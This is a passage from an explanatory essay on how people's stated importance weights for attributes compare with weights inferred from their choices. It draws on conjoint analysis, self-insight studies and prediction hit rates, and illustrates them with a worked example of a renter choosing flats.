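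Individual estimates can also remain very uncertain. Allenby and colleagues plot the part-worths of one randomly selected customer and find a wide spread of plausible values for each. They warn that using only the averages of these values leads to overconfident predictions. The method also pulls estimates for people with unusual priorities towards everyone else's. If the renter with the −0.09 coefficient really hates commuting that much, part of the gap between her stated and inferred weights will come from other people's preferences.

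### When the model doesn't fit the person

More answers reduce random error, but they don't correct the error from leaving out an attribute. Suppose that flats near the flat-hunter's office are noisy, and that every minute closer adds noise that lowers her utility by 0.02. If the analyst fits a model with no noise attribute to her real choices, the commute coefficient will come out at about −0.03 instead of −0.05. The analyst will conclude that she doesn't mind commuting much, because her dislike of the noise near work offsets part of her dislike of commuting.

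Logit coefficients also mix the strength of a preference with the consistency of choices. If all the flat-hunter's coefficients were twice as large, the utility difference between flats A and B would be −0.5, and she would pick A 38% of the time instead of 44%. The analyst can't tell whether she cares twice as much about everything or chooses more consistently. The ratios between her coefficients stay the same, so a minute is still worth $10 and her importance percentages don't change. But a difference between her raw commute coefficient and someone else's doesn't show that one of them cares more about commuting.

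People can differ greatly in how consistently they choose. Xing analyses data from 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference in accuracy between the bars raised the log-odds of a correct choice six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least.

A different kind of error arises when people don't weigh attributes against each other. Suppose a renter rejects any commute over 40 minutes and otherwise takes the cheapest flat. A model with a single coefficient for commute minutes would imply that she would pay more rent to cut her commute from 30 minutes to 10, when in fact she would pay nothing extra. Estimating a separate part-worth for each commute level could correct that mistake, but would still imply that a low enough rent could make up for a 50-minute commute.

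Such a model may still predict her choices fairly well. Green and Srinivasan argue that additive models usually predict well even if the real decision process is more complex, though possibly less well when options that are better on one attribute tend to be worse on another. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the weights describe how someone decides. Beckstead discusses a study that fitted two models, a regression and a simple rule of thumb, to 100 decisions by each of a group of medical practitioners. The practitioners used an average of 3.13 cues according to the regression and 1.22 according to the rule of thumb. Cues were counted differently for each model, so the study doesn't establish how many the practitioners actually used.

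Weights may also change with the number of attributes shown. Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue had less effect on people's intuitive predictions when more cues were available. A model in which people average the cues can produce this pattern, but an additive model with fixed weights can't.

### Value and attention

People can only respond to differences that they notice. Xing represents this by changing the logit model. In the ordinary version, the log-odds of choosing A over B, or log(P / (1 − P)), equal the difference in utility. In Xing's version,

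log-odds of A over B = η + β × (V_A − V_B)

V is the value a person would give an option after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β is larger when she pays more attention to the comparison or finds the difference easier to see. The term η is a tendency to pick one option for some other reason, such as its position on the page.

If β is the same for every comparison and η is zero, limited attention only rescales the values, without changing their ratios. But when β varies, a 50–50 split may mean either that two options are equally good or that one is much better in a way that people rarely notice.

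Varying attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better option in every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting logit scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. B scores higher than A because people see B's advantage over C more easily than A's.

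Collecting more choices of the same kind would not solve this. Xing proves that for any proposed values, some combination of β and η reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. To separate value from attention, an analyst needs either an assumption, such as equal attention to every pair, or information from outside the choices. The same ambiguity can affect attribute weights. If the flat-hunter overlooks floor area often enough to halve its effect on her choices, her inferred weights become 55%, 36% and 9%. Someone who always notices floor area but cares half as much about it would have exactly the same inferred weights.

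Log-odds that don't add up are one sign of a problem. In the example, A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2, so A should beat C by 2.4, but A beats C by only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Inconsistent cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where every model had a single true score. The excess was statistically significant, but it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Combining votes from different people and prompts could also have produced it, so it isn't strong evidence that attention was the cause.

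Response times may provide some of the missing information. In the task with the bars, people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice contained a little information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself contained almost none. But the bars were in plain view. If a tenant never notices a clause in the lease that allows the landlord to raise the rent, the time she takes to choose can't show how much it would have mattered to her.

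## How closely stated and inferred weights agree

Researchers usually compare stated and inferred weights in a single sitting. A person judges a few dozen cases, then divides 100 points among the attributes or rates how important each one was. The researcher fits a regression to the judgements to infer the weights. Psychologists call the match between the weights people report and those that govern their judgements *self-insight*. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, reviews this work and describes average self-insight as moderate, better than chance but well short of perfect.

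Stated and inferred weights agree moderately, but it is hard to be more precise because results differ so much between studies and between people. Some measures of agreement also make poor self-insight look good.

### How well stated weights reproduce judgements

A researcher can put someone's stated weights into the additive formula, calculate a score for every case, and see how much of the variation in the person's judgements the scores explain. Cook and Stewart did this in 1975 with people at a university, who judged 50 applications for financial aid, each described by three attributes, and 50 applications to graduate school, each described by seven. Groups of 16 to 29 people reported their weights in seven ways. Some divided 100 points, some compared attributes in pairs, and some estimated how many of their 50 judgements each attribute had influenced. The table gives the ranges across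 the seven methods, as reported in Harries's review.

| Applications | Attributes | Variation explained by stated weights | Variation explained by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid | 3 | 72–76% | 79–83% |
| Graduate school | 7 | 49–58% | 67–76% |

The number of attributes greatly affected how closely stated and inferred weights agreed, while the method of asking made little difference. With three attributes, stated weights explained on average 91% as much variation as the regression did, compared with 74% with seven.

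The comparison favours the regression, because its weights are fitted to the same judgements it is tested on. With seven attributes and 50 cases, the usual correction for this lowers the variance it explains from an average of 71% to about 66%. The stated weights explained an average of 52%, so most of the gap remains.

The financial aid result is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible weights do well with three attributes. The flat-hunter's utility implies weights of 50, 33 and 17, but she gave 40, 30 and 30 points. If the three scores vary equally and independently across flats, her points explain 93% of the variation in her utility. Equal weights explain 86%, and they require no self-knowledge beyond knowing that low rent is good. Researchers should therefore measure how much better stated weights do than equal ones.

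Cook and Stewart's stated weights did better than equal weights, but other researchers have had mixed results. Kirwan and colleagues (1986) asked 89 doctors to assess cases of rheumatoid arthritis described by ten attributes. According to Harries, the doctors' stated weights explained 39% of the variation in their judgements, equal weights 41% and regression weights 73%. For 49 of the 89 doctors, equal weights worked better than stated weights. When Fisch and colleagues (1981) studied doctors' judgements about depression, stated weights explained 49% of the variation, about twice as much as equal weights did.

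### Correlations between the weights

Correlating the two sets of weights avoids this problem, because equal weights don't correlate with anything, but the results vary even more. Reilly and Doherty (1989) had 40 students assess jobs with 19 attributes. Harries's table lists an average correlation of 0.20 for importance ratings the students made before the task and 0.44 for ratings they made after it, so they may have learned about their priorities by judging the jobs. Luckett and Hirst (1989) found average correlations between 0.76 and 0.86 in four groups.

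In a second study, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had students assess possible roommates. Some students saw six attributes and others saw twelve, and the attributes were either uncorrelated or correlated as in real life.

| Roommate attributes | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Six, uncorrelated | 0.43 |
| Six, realistically correlated | 0.66 |
| Twelve, uncorrelated | 0.69 |
| Twelve, realistically correlated | 0.92 |

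Harries calls the highest figure, 0.92, a correlation in one chapter and a Fisher's z (a transformed correlation) in another. If it is a z, the correlation is only 0.73. If all four figures are z values, the other correlations are 0.41, 0.58 and 0.60. The order stays the same, but 0.73 is well below the near-perfect self-insight that a correlation of 0.92 would suggest.

Agreement improved with more attributes here but got worse in Cook and Stewart's study. Harries suggests that the number of attributes people left unused may explain the difference, since it rose sharply between the six-attribute and twelve-attribute roommate tasks. People can fairly easily tell that an attribute didn't matter to them, and getting this right raises the correlation. The flat-hunter's points correlate with her true weights at 0.87. If an analyst adds three attributes that she doesn't care about, such as the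 colour of the front door, and she correctly gives them no points, the correlation rises to 0.93, even though her account of rent, commuting and space is no more accurate than before.

A high correlation can also hide a serious error. The flat-hunter's correlation of 0.87 suggests that she knows herself well, but her points imply that an extra square metre is worth more than twice as much rent to her as her choices show.

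### Minor attributes get too many points

As is typical, the flat-hunter gave too few points to rent, her most important attribute, and too many to floor area, her least important. Harries reports that Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, pointed out that people tend to overestimate the importance of minor attributes and underestimate that of a few major ones. Several later studies found the same pattern. Stated weights are more even than inferred weights, and people rarely give an attribute a weight of zero.

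Summers and colleagues (1970) had 131 students assess nations using four attributes. Of the students, 98% said they used all four, but the researchers found that only 26% did.

The students assessed 175 cases, so this result is unlikely to be due to a shortage of judgements, which can make people seem to ignore attributes they use. In Harries's own studies, an attribute counts as used if its weight is statistically significant. By that standard, an attribute that explained much more than half a percent of the variation in a typical student's judgements would have counted as used. The students may still have been telling the truth in a sense, since someone can read a figure and think about it every time but hardly ever change her answer because of it.

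Random error in inferred weights could make stated weights look too flat by comparison. Errors spread the inferred weights out, and the attribute with the largest one is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. A person who reported her weights correctly would then seem to understate the weight of her main attribute. Suppose one of Reilly and Doherty's students relied equally on four of twelve uncorrelated attributes. With the 70 judgements the researchers used for fitting, each of the four standardized coefficients would be about 0.43, with a standard error of about 0.07. The largest of the four estimates would average about 0.50. That exaggerates the attribute's weight by about a sixth, which is worth correcting for but can't make the other three attributes seem to have no weight.

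The question format has a much larger effect on how flat the weights are. In Chrzan and Golovashkina's restaurant survey, ratings gave much flatter weights than best-worst scaling did. Compared with the same set of choices, the ratings would probably look too flat and the best-worst scores too steep. Most judgement studies used ratings or asked people to divide 100 points among the attributes, so the tendency to overstate minor attributes is well established for those formats but may not apply to every format.

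### Agreement in consumer research

In *A comparison of importance weights and willingness-to-pay measures derived from choice-based conjoint*, Louviere and Islam (2008) compared two direct measures, best-worst scaling and constant-sum allocation, with two indirect measures from choice experiments. Measures of the same type agreed closely, but direct and indirect measures agreed less well with each other.

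Both indirect measures start from people's choices between whole options, so they should agree. The agreement between the direct measures is more informative because it suggests that people have something fairly consistent to report about importance, even if it isn't what drives their choices. But Louviere and Islam also found that the indirect measures seemed to depend on which attributes the researcher included. No stated weight could match an inferred weight under every list of attributes, so some of the disagreement comes from the researcher's list rather than from the respondent.

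Older consumer studies are harder to reconcile. Martin and Winteregg review several in *The Validity of Alternative Measures of Attribute Importance*. Sheluga and colleagues (1979) found a correlation of only 0.38 between direct ratings and conjoint weights, while Heeler and colleagues (1979) found 0.59. Jaccard and colleagues (1986) compared six measures of importance for cars and birth control, and only 4 of the 30 correlations were above 0.50. But Danes and colleagues (1980) asked students about spring break destinations and found a correlation of about 0.95 between conjoint results and a measure based on people's own probability judgements.

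Martin and Winteregg propose that experience with buying the product explains the conflict. The students in the car study had probably bought few cars, while students had already chosen spring break destinations and thought about the consequences. The idea is reasonable, but the studies also differed in their products and measures, so comparing them can't show that experience caused the conflicting results.

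### How much of the gap is measurement error?

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of self-insight involve two attempts to recover a person's weights. A statistician estimates them from the person's judgements, and the person tries to describe them. Either attempt can go wrong, so a low correlation between the two sets of weights doesn't show that the person lacks self-insight.

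Random error in both sets of weights lowers the correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of inferred weights)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same person's weights. Leigh, MacKay and Summers (1984) measured people's weights twice and, as Martin and Winteregg report, found reliabilities of 0.41 to 0.54 for different kinds of conjoint weights and 0.38 to 0.51 for different kinds of stated weights. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities sets a ceiling on the correlation between stated and inferred weights. If 0.50 and 0.45 are typical reliabilities, **even people with perfect self-insight would show a correlation of only about 0.47**. The lowest pair of reliabilities gives a ceiling of 0.39, and the highest gives 0.52.

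Some low correlations may therefore understate how closely stated and inferred weights agree. If the measures used by Sheluga and colleagues were equally unreliable, their correlation of 0.38 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.80.

Unreliable weights can't fully explain the disagreement in every study, though. Some of the correlations in judgement studies are well above 0.47, so the weights in those studies must have been more reliable. For example, the true coefficients of the student with four important attributes vary much more than the error in them, which gives her inferred weights a reliability of about 0.90. If her stated weights had a reliability of 0.45, the ceiling on the correlation would be 0.64, and more reliable stated weights would raise it further. Heeler and colleagues reported reliabilities of 0.81 for self-reports and 0.71 for conjoint weights, although they used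 a form of agreement between raters instead of measuring people twice. Correcting their observed correlation of 0.59 with those figures would give a true correlation of 0.78, which still leaves a real gap between stated and inferred weights.

Correcting for unreliability can also overstate agreement. If someone's priorities really change between two sessions, the change lowers the measured reliability but not the agreement between stated and inferred weights taken in the same session. Dividing by the low reliability then makes their self-insight look better than it is.

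The formula corrects only for random error. If everyone rates minor attributes too generously, it won't remove the bias and may not even show it. Weights of 40, 33 and 27 correlate almost perfectly with weights of 50, 33 and 17, so more reliable measurement would not reveal that the first set is too flat.

Leigh, MacKay and Summers found much higher reliability when they used the weights to score whole options, at 0.79 for conjoint analysis and 0.85 for self-reports. Two sets of noisy weights often produce similar totals, because an error on one attribute may hardly affect the score or may cancel an error on another. So an analyst can rank flats fairly reliably even when the estimated importance of the commute is unreliable.

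### Picking one's own weights out of a set

Perhaps people know their weights but can't express them as numbers, since few have ever had to divide 100 points among their reasons for a decision. Reilly and Doherty avoided this problem with a recognition test. They showed each student the fitted weights of everyone in the group and asked which set was the student's own. In both of their studies, students picked the right set far more often than they would have by chance.

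Harries ran a similar test with British family doctors. Each doctor had already judged how likely they would be to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. An average of ten months later, the doctor looked at twelve bar charts of weights, including their own, and chose three that might be theirs. Random guessing would include the right chart 25% of the time.

| Drug decision | Picked their fitted weights | Picked their stated weights |
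|---|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drugs | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Migraine prevention | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 1 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The results for lipid-lowering drugs and migraine are better than chance, but the last row includes too few doctors to support a firm conclusion. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, the published report of the experiment, stresses that doctors were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights the researchers had calculated. If the stated weights captured what the doctors believed about themselves, one would expect the doctors to find them more familiar than the calculated weights, although a bar chart may be hard to remember after ten months.

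Recognition provides evidence that stated weights alone can't. A doctor who only repeated textbook advice about cholesterol would get a respectable correlation between her stated and fitted weights, because most doctors' decisions roughly follow the textbooks. But to pick her own chart out of twelve, she has to know something about how her decisions differ from her colleagues', which she can't learn from a textbook.

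The flat-hunter may not need to know much about her own weights to pick them out. In an invented test, she sees her fitted weights of 50, 33 and 17 beside two other people's, which are 20, 50, 30 and 25, 25, 50. If she picks the set closest to the 40, 30 and 30 points she gave, she picks her own. If one of the other sets is replaced with that of someone who weights everything equally, she picks that one instead, even though her self-knowledge hasn't changed.

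Reilly and Doherty's results fit this explanation. Recognition was best with twelve uncorrelated attributes, when students' judgements also differed most from each other. When the twelve attributes were realistically correlated, students' stated and fitted weights agreed more closely, but recognition was worse. Harries likewise found that doctors who recognized their fitted weights had given only slightly more accurate stated weights than those who didn't. The average correlations were 0.68 versus 0.63 for lipid-lowering drugs and 0.72 versus 0.69 for migraine, and neither difference was significant.

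The success rates suggest that the doctors only partly knew their fitted weights. If some doctors knew them for certain and the others guessed, 17 successes out of 30 would mean that about 42% knew. For migraine, the figure would be 20%. But most of the doctors probably knew a little, for example that they took smoking more seriously than their colleagues did.

### Stable choices and longer lists of reasons

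More recently, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public in sessions over several days which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on up to eight attributes, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and some were repeated, which let the researchers see how often people changed their answers. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how far each person's models agreed.

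At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each attribute had influenced them, ranked the attributes, and could describe their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each attribute's importance in the fitted models, which they measured by how much the attribute contributed to predictions.

The importance scores of people with stable choices were further from their inferred weights than those of people whose choices varied, though one might expect the opposite. The researchers think this is probably because people with stable choices relied on very few attributes but still reported several as relevant. This result about kidneys looks similar to Summers's result about nations.

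The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only the 132 who completed all five sessions gave self-reports. They may be unusually conscientious, since they were willing to make 300 decisions about kidneys. The difference between groups in the importance scores was also borderline (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings (p = 0.65) or written descriptions (p = 0.25) matched their choices. If there were no real differences and the three tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.05 about 14% of the time.

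Erratic choices could also produce the pattern without any difference in self-insight. If someone answers carelessly, random error gives nearly every attribute some apparent influence, so her inferred weights come out flat. If she also gives fairly even importance scores, as most people do, her scores will match her inferred weights well. A steady person who gives the same even scores gets a poor match because her inferred weights are concentrated on one or two attributes. Harries makes the related point that a doctor who habitually states nearly equal weights will appear to have excellent self-insight whenever she happens to use the attributes nearly equally.

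### Attributes people say they ignored

Researchers who model choices call it *attribute non-attendance* when a person ignores an attribute in making a decision. Non-attendance is stated if the person reports ignoring the attribute, and inferred if the attribute has no detectable effect on their choices. An analyst who accepts the person's report can set the attribute's weight to zero instead of estimating it, which is tempting when there are only a handful of choices per person.

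People tend to report using attributes that hardly affect their judgements, so an attribute that someone says she ignored probably has a small weight. This gives some support to treating the weight as zero, but a small weight may still be above zero. Someone who says she ignored floor area may mean that it never settled her choice, that she stopped looking at it after the first few choices, or that all the flats she saw were about the same size. A person who ignores the difference between 48 and 52 square metres may still care about the difference between 40 and 60.

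People's reports may also reflect which attributes they look at more than which ones they use. In another of Harries's experiments, 30 doctors had to uncover each piece of information about a patient before they could read it. The importance they had assigned to each piece resembled how often they uncovered it more closely than how much they relied on it. In the study by Heeler and colleagues, participants looked up product information on a display board. What they looked up correlated at 0.53 with their self-reports but at only 0.32 with their conjoint weights.

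If "I ignored it" means "I didn't look at it", stated non-attendance is good evidence of a zero weight in that particular task, because information can't affect a choice if the person never sees it. But it is poor evidence of how much the attribute would matter to her if she did look. A tenant who ignored the floor areas because they were in small print at the bottom of the page may still care about how big her home is.

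Her choices may not settle the matter, either. If another renter's choices give a floor-area coefficient of 0.02 per square metre with a standard error of 0.02, they are compatible with zero but also with 0.05, the flat-hunter's coefficient. Other cutoffs have similar problems. Keswani and colleagues counted an attribute as used if it had more than 10% of a person's total importance. With eight attributes, someone who relied on all of them equally would have only 12.5% on each, so a person could give real weight to several attributes that fell just below 10%.

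Wrongly setting a weight to zero can lead to bad recommendations. If an analyst set the flat-hunter's weight for floor area to zero, her other weights would become 60% for rent and 40% for the commute. The analyst would then recommend a 40-square-metre flat over a 60-square-metre one with the same commute to save her a dollar a month, although the extra space is worth $200 a month to her. Even if her real coefficient for floor area were half as large, the space would be worth $100 a month.

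It is safer to treat her statement as evidence of a low weight. This is straightforward in hierarchical estimation, where the analyst can give people who say they ignored an attribute a separate group average. In an invented example, the floor-area coefficients among those people have an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. One of them has a coefficient of 0.03 when estimated from her choices alone, with a standard error of 0.02. The formula from the previous section puts a weight of 0.2 on her own estimate and gives her a coefficient of 0.014. If an extra dollar of rent lowers her utility by 0.005 points, as it does for the flat-hunter, an extra square metre is worth $2.80 to her, compared with $10 for the flat-hunter.

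If everyone who said they ignored floor area really did ignore it, the group's average weight and standard deviation would both be close to zero, and so would each person's estimate, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether to believe them. The exception is an attribute such as the colour of the front door, whose whole range is worth very little even at the highest plausible weight. The analyst can safely drop it, whether or not anyone claims to have ignored it.

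## Which weights predict later choices better

Researchers can't observe a person's true weights, so they usually compare stated and inferred weights by how well they predict choices. They use each set to score options that weren't used to estimate the weights, then check how often the person picks the highest-scoring option. The share of correct predictions is called the *hit rate*.

Stated weights have often predicted later choices about as well as inferred weights, and sometimes better. This is a good reason to take stated weights seriously, but weights can predict most choices even when they are badly wrong.

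### Chance and the ceiling

A hit rate has to be compared with chance, which is 25% when people choose among four options and 12.5% when they choose among eight. It also has a ceiling below 100%, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a renter choosing between two flats picks the one she really prefers with probability π. If she faces the same choice again, her two answers match with probability

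p = π² + (1 − π)²

Solving for π gives

π = (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

In *An Empirical Comparison of CBC and AHP for Measuring Consumer Preferences* (Meißner and Decker, 2009), people chose among the same three coffee machines twice, and about 77% chose the same one both times. The formula then gives a ceiling on accuracy of about 87%, so even a perfect account of people's preferences would have mispredicted about one choice in eight. Allowing for the third option barely changes this ceiling.

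Measuring someone's preferences might also change them. In an experiment reported in *Models of Job Preference for Stanford MBA's '78*, Montgomery and Wittink had some students evaluate hypothetical jobs before choosing between real offers. The exercise didn't seem to affect how accurately the researchers could predict which job a student took, but their accuracy in predicting how students ranked the offers did differ between those who had done the exercise and those who hadn't.

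### The main contests

Green and Helsen (1989), in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, studied a choice much like the flat-hunter's. They recruited 99 business students, most of whom were renting near their university or thinking about it. Six attributes described each flat: walking time to classes, noise, safety, condition, living space and rent. The students rated the levels of each attribute, divided 100 points among the attributes, and then rated how likely they would be to rent each of 18 flats. The researchers built one model of each student from the points and another from a regression on the 18 ratings. They then used both models to predict the student's favourite in two new batches of eight flats.

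Meißner and Decker's coffee machines also had six attributes. One group of 61 people compared two attributes or two levels at a time and chose a phrase to describe the strength of their preference, a method called the *analytic hierarchy process*. Another group of 58 people made 13 choices among whole machines, and the researchers estimated their part-worths with a hierarchical model.

Netzer and Srinivasan tested their adaptive procedure on digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14. They randomly assigned people to methods, had everyone rank sets of four products, and compared how well the methods predicted those rankings. One rival method was *adaptive conjoint analysis*, in which a computer follows up ordinary importance ratings with comparisons between partly described products. Another, the *fast polyhedral method*, works similarly but chooses its comparisons differently.

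| Products | Number of people | Options per choice | Hit rate, stated weights | Hit rate, conjoint methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats, rent unrelated to quality | 45 | 8 | 62% | 62% |
| Flats, better ones slightly dearer | 54 | 8 | 64% | 55% |
| Coffee machines | 119 | 3 | 68% | 70% |
| Cameras | 151 | 4 | 61% (adaptive), 45% (ratings) | 40% (adaptive conjoint), 44% (polyhedral) |
| Laptops | 189 | 4 | 54% (adaptive), 46% (fixed pairs) | 46% (adaptive conjoint) |

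The differences for flats and coffee machines are not statistically significant. In the flat study, the regression had the advantage of predicting the same kind of rating it was fitted to. But it estimated 13 numbers from 18 ratings, so its part-worths must have contained a lot of random error. More ratings would probably have reduced this error, if the students had kept paying attention.

In the coffee study, the stated and conjoint weights had equal hit rates, but the stated weights predicted each machine's share of choices with an average error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the conjoint weights. A model that wrongly assigns ten people to a machine and misses ten others who chose it still gets that machine's share right, so the conjoint model's mistakes must have cancelled out less. But the study had only two different choice tasks, so one unusually attractive machine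 could account for much of the gap.

Both conjoint methods in the camera and laptop studies start from stated weights, so the studies don't cleanly separate stated from inferred weights. The most useful comparison is therefore between predictions for the same people before and after the conjoint stage. In the camera study, people's importance ratings alone predicted 45% of their choices. After 21 comparisons between partly described cameras, the hit rate averaged 42%, so the extra questions hadn't helped. Netzer and Srinivasan point out that Srinivasan and Park found much the same in 1997, when a conjoint exercise tailored to each person's most important attributes didn't improve on the predictions of a self-explicated survey.

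Asking people directly does not always work well either. In the laptop study, one group divided points between attributes in a fixed set of 21 pairs, with no ranking and no adaptive choice of questions. Their stated weights predicted no better than adaptive conjoint analysis. The adaptive procedure for stating weights also lost much of its lead over conjoint when hierarchical estimation used data from the whole group to estimate each person's weights in both methods. The difference shrank to 55% against 51% and was no longer significant. With cameras, the lead stayed large.

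Meißner and Decker list seven earlier comparisons of conjoint analysis with the analytic hierarchy process, which asks people directly how important each attribute is. In the five comparisons with six or fewer attributes, conjoint analysis did better in three, the direct questions did better in one, and one was roughly a draw. In the two with more than six, the direct questions did better in both. This makes sense, since a person can take in six facts about a flat much more easily than fourteen, and people's reactions to an option can't reveal much about what matters to them if they can't take in the whole option. But seven comparisons with different products and respondents are too few to establish a rule.

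Other evidence is similarly mixed. Green and Helsen cite Akaah and Korgaonkar (1983) as evidence that traditional conjoint analysis holds up well against methods that pool answers across people. Netzer and Srinivasan describe the evidence for adding conjoint questions to self-explicated ones as mixed, citing Agarwal and Green (1991) among others. *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, a review of the field by Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2000), reports that studies have often failed to find the assumed superiority of conjoint analysis. They consider this a serious practical matter because self-explicated surveys take less time and money.

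Most of these tests used hypothetical choices made during the survey, but Srinivasan's 1988 test of his two-stage procedure used real ones. MBA students described their preferences about jobs, and he used their answers to predict the jobs they chose a few months later. His predictions were slightly better than those of an earlier study that had used trade-off analysis, a form of conjoint analysis, on the same problem. A small difference between separate studies proves little, but the result suggests that stated weights can predict important real decisions, not just hypothetical choices in a survey.

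The comparisons are also too small to detect modest differences. Meißner and Decker had about 120 predictions per method, so a difference between methods had to be roughly 12 percentage points to be significant. Their result rules out a very large difference, but stated weights could easily be five points better or worse.

### Would steeper weights predict better?

Stated weights tend to be too even, which one would expect to hurt their predictions. Netzer and Srinivasan tested this in the camera study by raising each person's weights to a power and rescaling them:

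new weight of j = (old weight of j)ᶜ / (sum of all the old weights, each raised to the power c)

A power c above 1 makes the weights steeper, and one below 1 flattens them. The adaptive weights predicted best with c between 0.7 and 0.8, so they were slightly too steep. Ordinary importance ratings predicted best with c at 1, so steepening them didn't help, even though they were only about half as spread out as the adaptive weights.

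A likely reason is that steepening exaggerates the errors in the ratings along with the real differences. If an analyst squares and rescales the flat-hunter's stated weights of 40, 30 and 30, they become about 47, 26.5 and 26.5. Her weight for rent moves closer to the 50 that her utility implies, but her weight for the commute falls further below the implied 33, and her weight for floor area is still far above the implied 17. Because she rated the commute and floor area equally, their weights stay equal whatever power the analyst uses.

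Better questions improved predictions more than stretching did. With only the camera ranking and one paired question, which compared each person's top attribute with the bottom one, the hit rate was 52%. With five paired questions it was 61%, the same as with the full set. It peaked at 64% after 13 questions, and Netzer and Srinivasan think the later drop may mean that people got tired. But with 104 predictions, the peak is only four more correct predictions than the full set gave, so the difference could easily be chance.

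### Why different weights make the same predictions

The table scores two flats from the logit example, A ($1,200, 20 minutes from work, 40 square metres) and B ($1,000, 40 minutes, 45 square metres), using three sets of weights for rent, commute and floor area. It assumes that the inferred weights are exactly right.

| Weights | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred: 50, 33, 17 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
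| Stated: 40, 30, 30 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Equal: 33, 33, 33 | 41.7 | 44.4 |

All three put flat B first. A prediction depends only on which total is higher, so the weights can change a good deal without affecting it. If one flat is better on every attribute, any positive weights will rank it first. The weights matter most when two flats are close in value, but the flat-hunter's choice between such flats is almost random. The wrong weights will therefore often predict her choice correctly, and even the right ones will often fail when the flats are close.

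Suppose she chooses between pairs of flats whose levels vary independently and evenly across her ranges, and her choices follow the logit model. Her true weights would predict about 74% of her choices, her stated weights about 73%, and equal weights about 72%. A researcher would need several thousand choices to reliably detect the difference in accuracy between her true and stated weights. Real inferred weights also contain random error, which could easily erase their one-point advantage.

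The same reasoning explains why crude weights can do well. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied predictions of outcomes such as students' grades in graduate school. His paper *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* reviews situations in which linear models with random weights, each with the right sign, predicted better than human judges and better than models fitted to the judges' judgements. His later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, reports that equal weights are also quite robust for predicting numerical outcomes.

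The advantage of equal weights is that they contain no random error, because nobody has to estimate them. A regression on a few dozen cases may get the size of a weight badly wrong, or even its sign. But Dawes's results are about predicting an outcome in the world, such as a grade. A judge's weights can predict grades poorly and still predict very well whom the judge will admit.

### When equal weights fail

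Equal weights work well only when the mix of options is favourable. The correlations in the table below are between the flats' scores on the three attributes, which run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). With a positive correlation, flats that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others, while with a negative one, renters have to give up one good thing to get another. The scores vary equally on all three attributes. The percentages show how much of the variation in the flat-hunter's utility each set of weights explains.

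| Correlation between each pair of attributes | Stated weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 97% | 95% |
| 0 | 93% | 86% |
| −0.4 | 74% | 46% |

If flats that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others, almost any positive weights will identify the better flats. Errors in the weights matter more when attributes conflict, because the ranking then depends on their relative weights. Housing attributes often conflict because landlords charge more for better flats.

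In an extreme case, the flats in a building differ only in size and rent, and each extra square metre adds $15 to the rent. An extra square metre is worth only $10 to the flat-hunter, so she prefers the smaller of any two flats. Under her stated weights, it is worth $22.50, and under equal weights, $30, so both sets of weights predict that she will choose the larger flat. The stated weights are therefore wrong about every pair in the building, although they did almost as well as the true weights on random pairs.

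Equal weights also do badly when the list includes attributes that the person doesn't care about. If an analyst adds three irrelevant attributes to the flat-hunter's list, all varying independently, equal weights explain only 43% of the variation in her utility instead of 86%. Her stated weights still explain 93% if she gives the new attributes no points. The analyst also can't use equal weights without knowing which levels of each attribute the person prefers. Most people prefer a lower rent, but an analyst can't know without asking whether a customer prefers a Canon camera to a Nikon.

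A fair test therefore needs options that involve trade-offs. Netzer and Srinivasan chose sets of cameras in which none was at least as good as another on every attribute. For each pair, they counted the attributes on which each camera was better, leaving out ties, and divided the difference between the two counts by their total. The result is 0 if each camera is better on the same number of attributes and 1 if one is better on all of them. It averaged 0.12 for the cameras, which means that one camera was better on about 56% of the attributes on which the two differed. For the laptops, it averaged 0.24, or about 62%. Counting advantages would have been of little use for predicting choices, especially among the cameras, so the adaptive procedure's lead is more impressive than the same lead would be with randomly chosen products.

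### Predicting, pricing and explaining

Analysts often use weights to put a dollar value on an improvement as well as to predict choices. They divide the utility of the improvement by the utility of a dollar. In a GPS device example from MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, each unit of utility is worth $2.46, so an improvement with a part-worth of 9.6 units is worth about $24.

Pricing an attribute requires much more accurate weights than predicting most choices does. The flat-hunter's three sets of weights differ by only about two percentage points in how accurately they predict her choices between random pairs of flats, but the values they imply for floor area differ by a factor of three.

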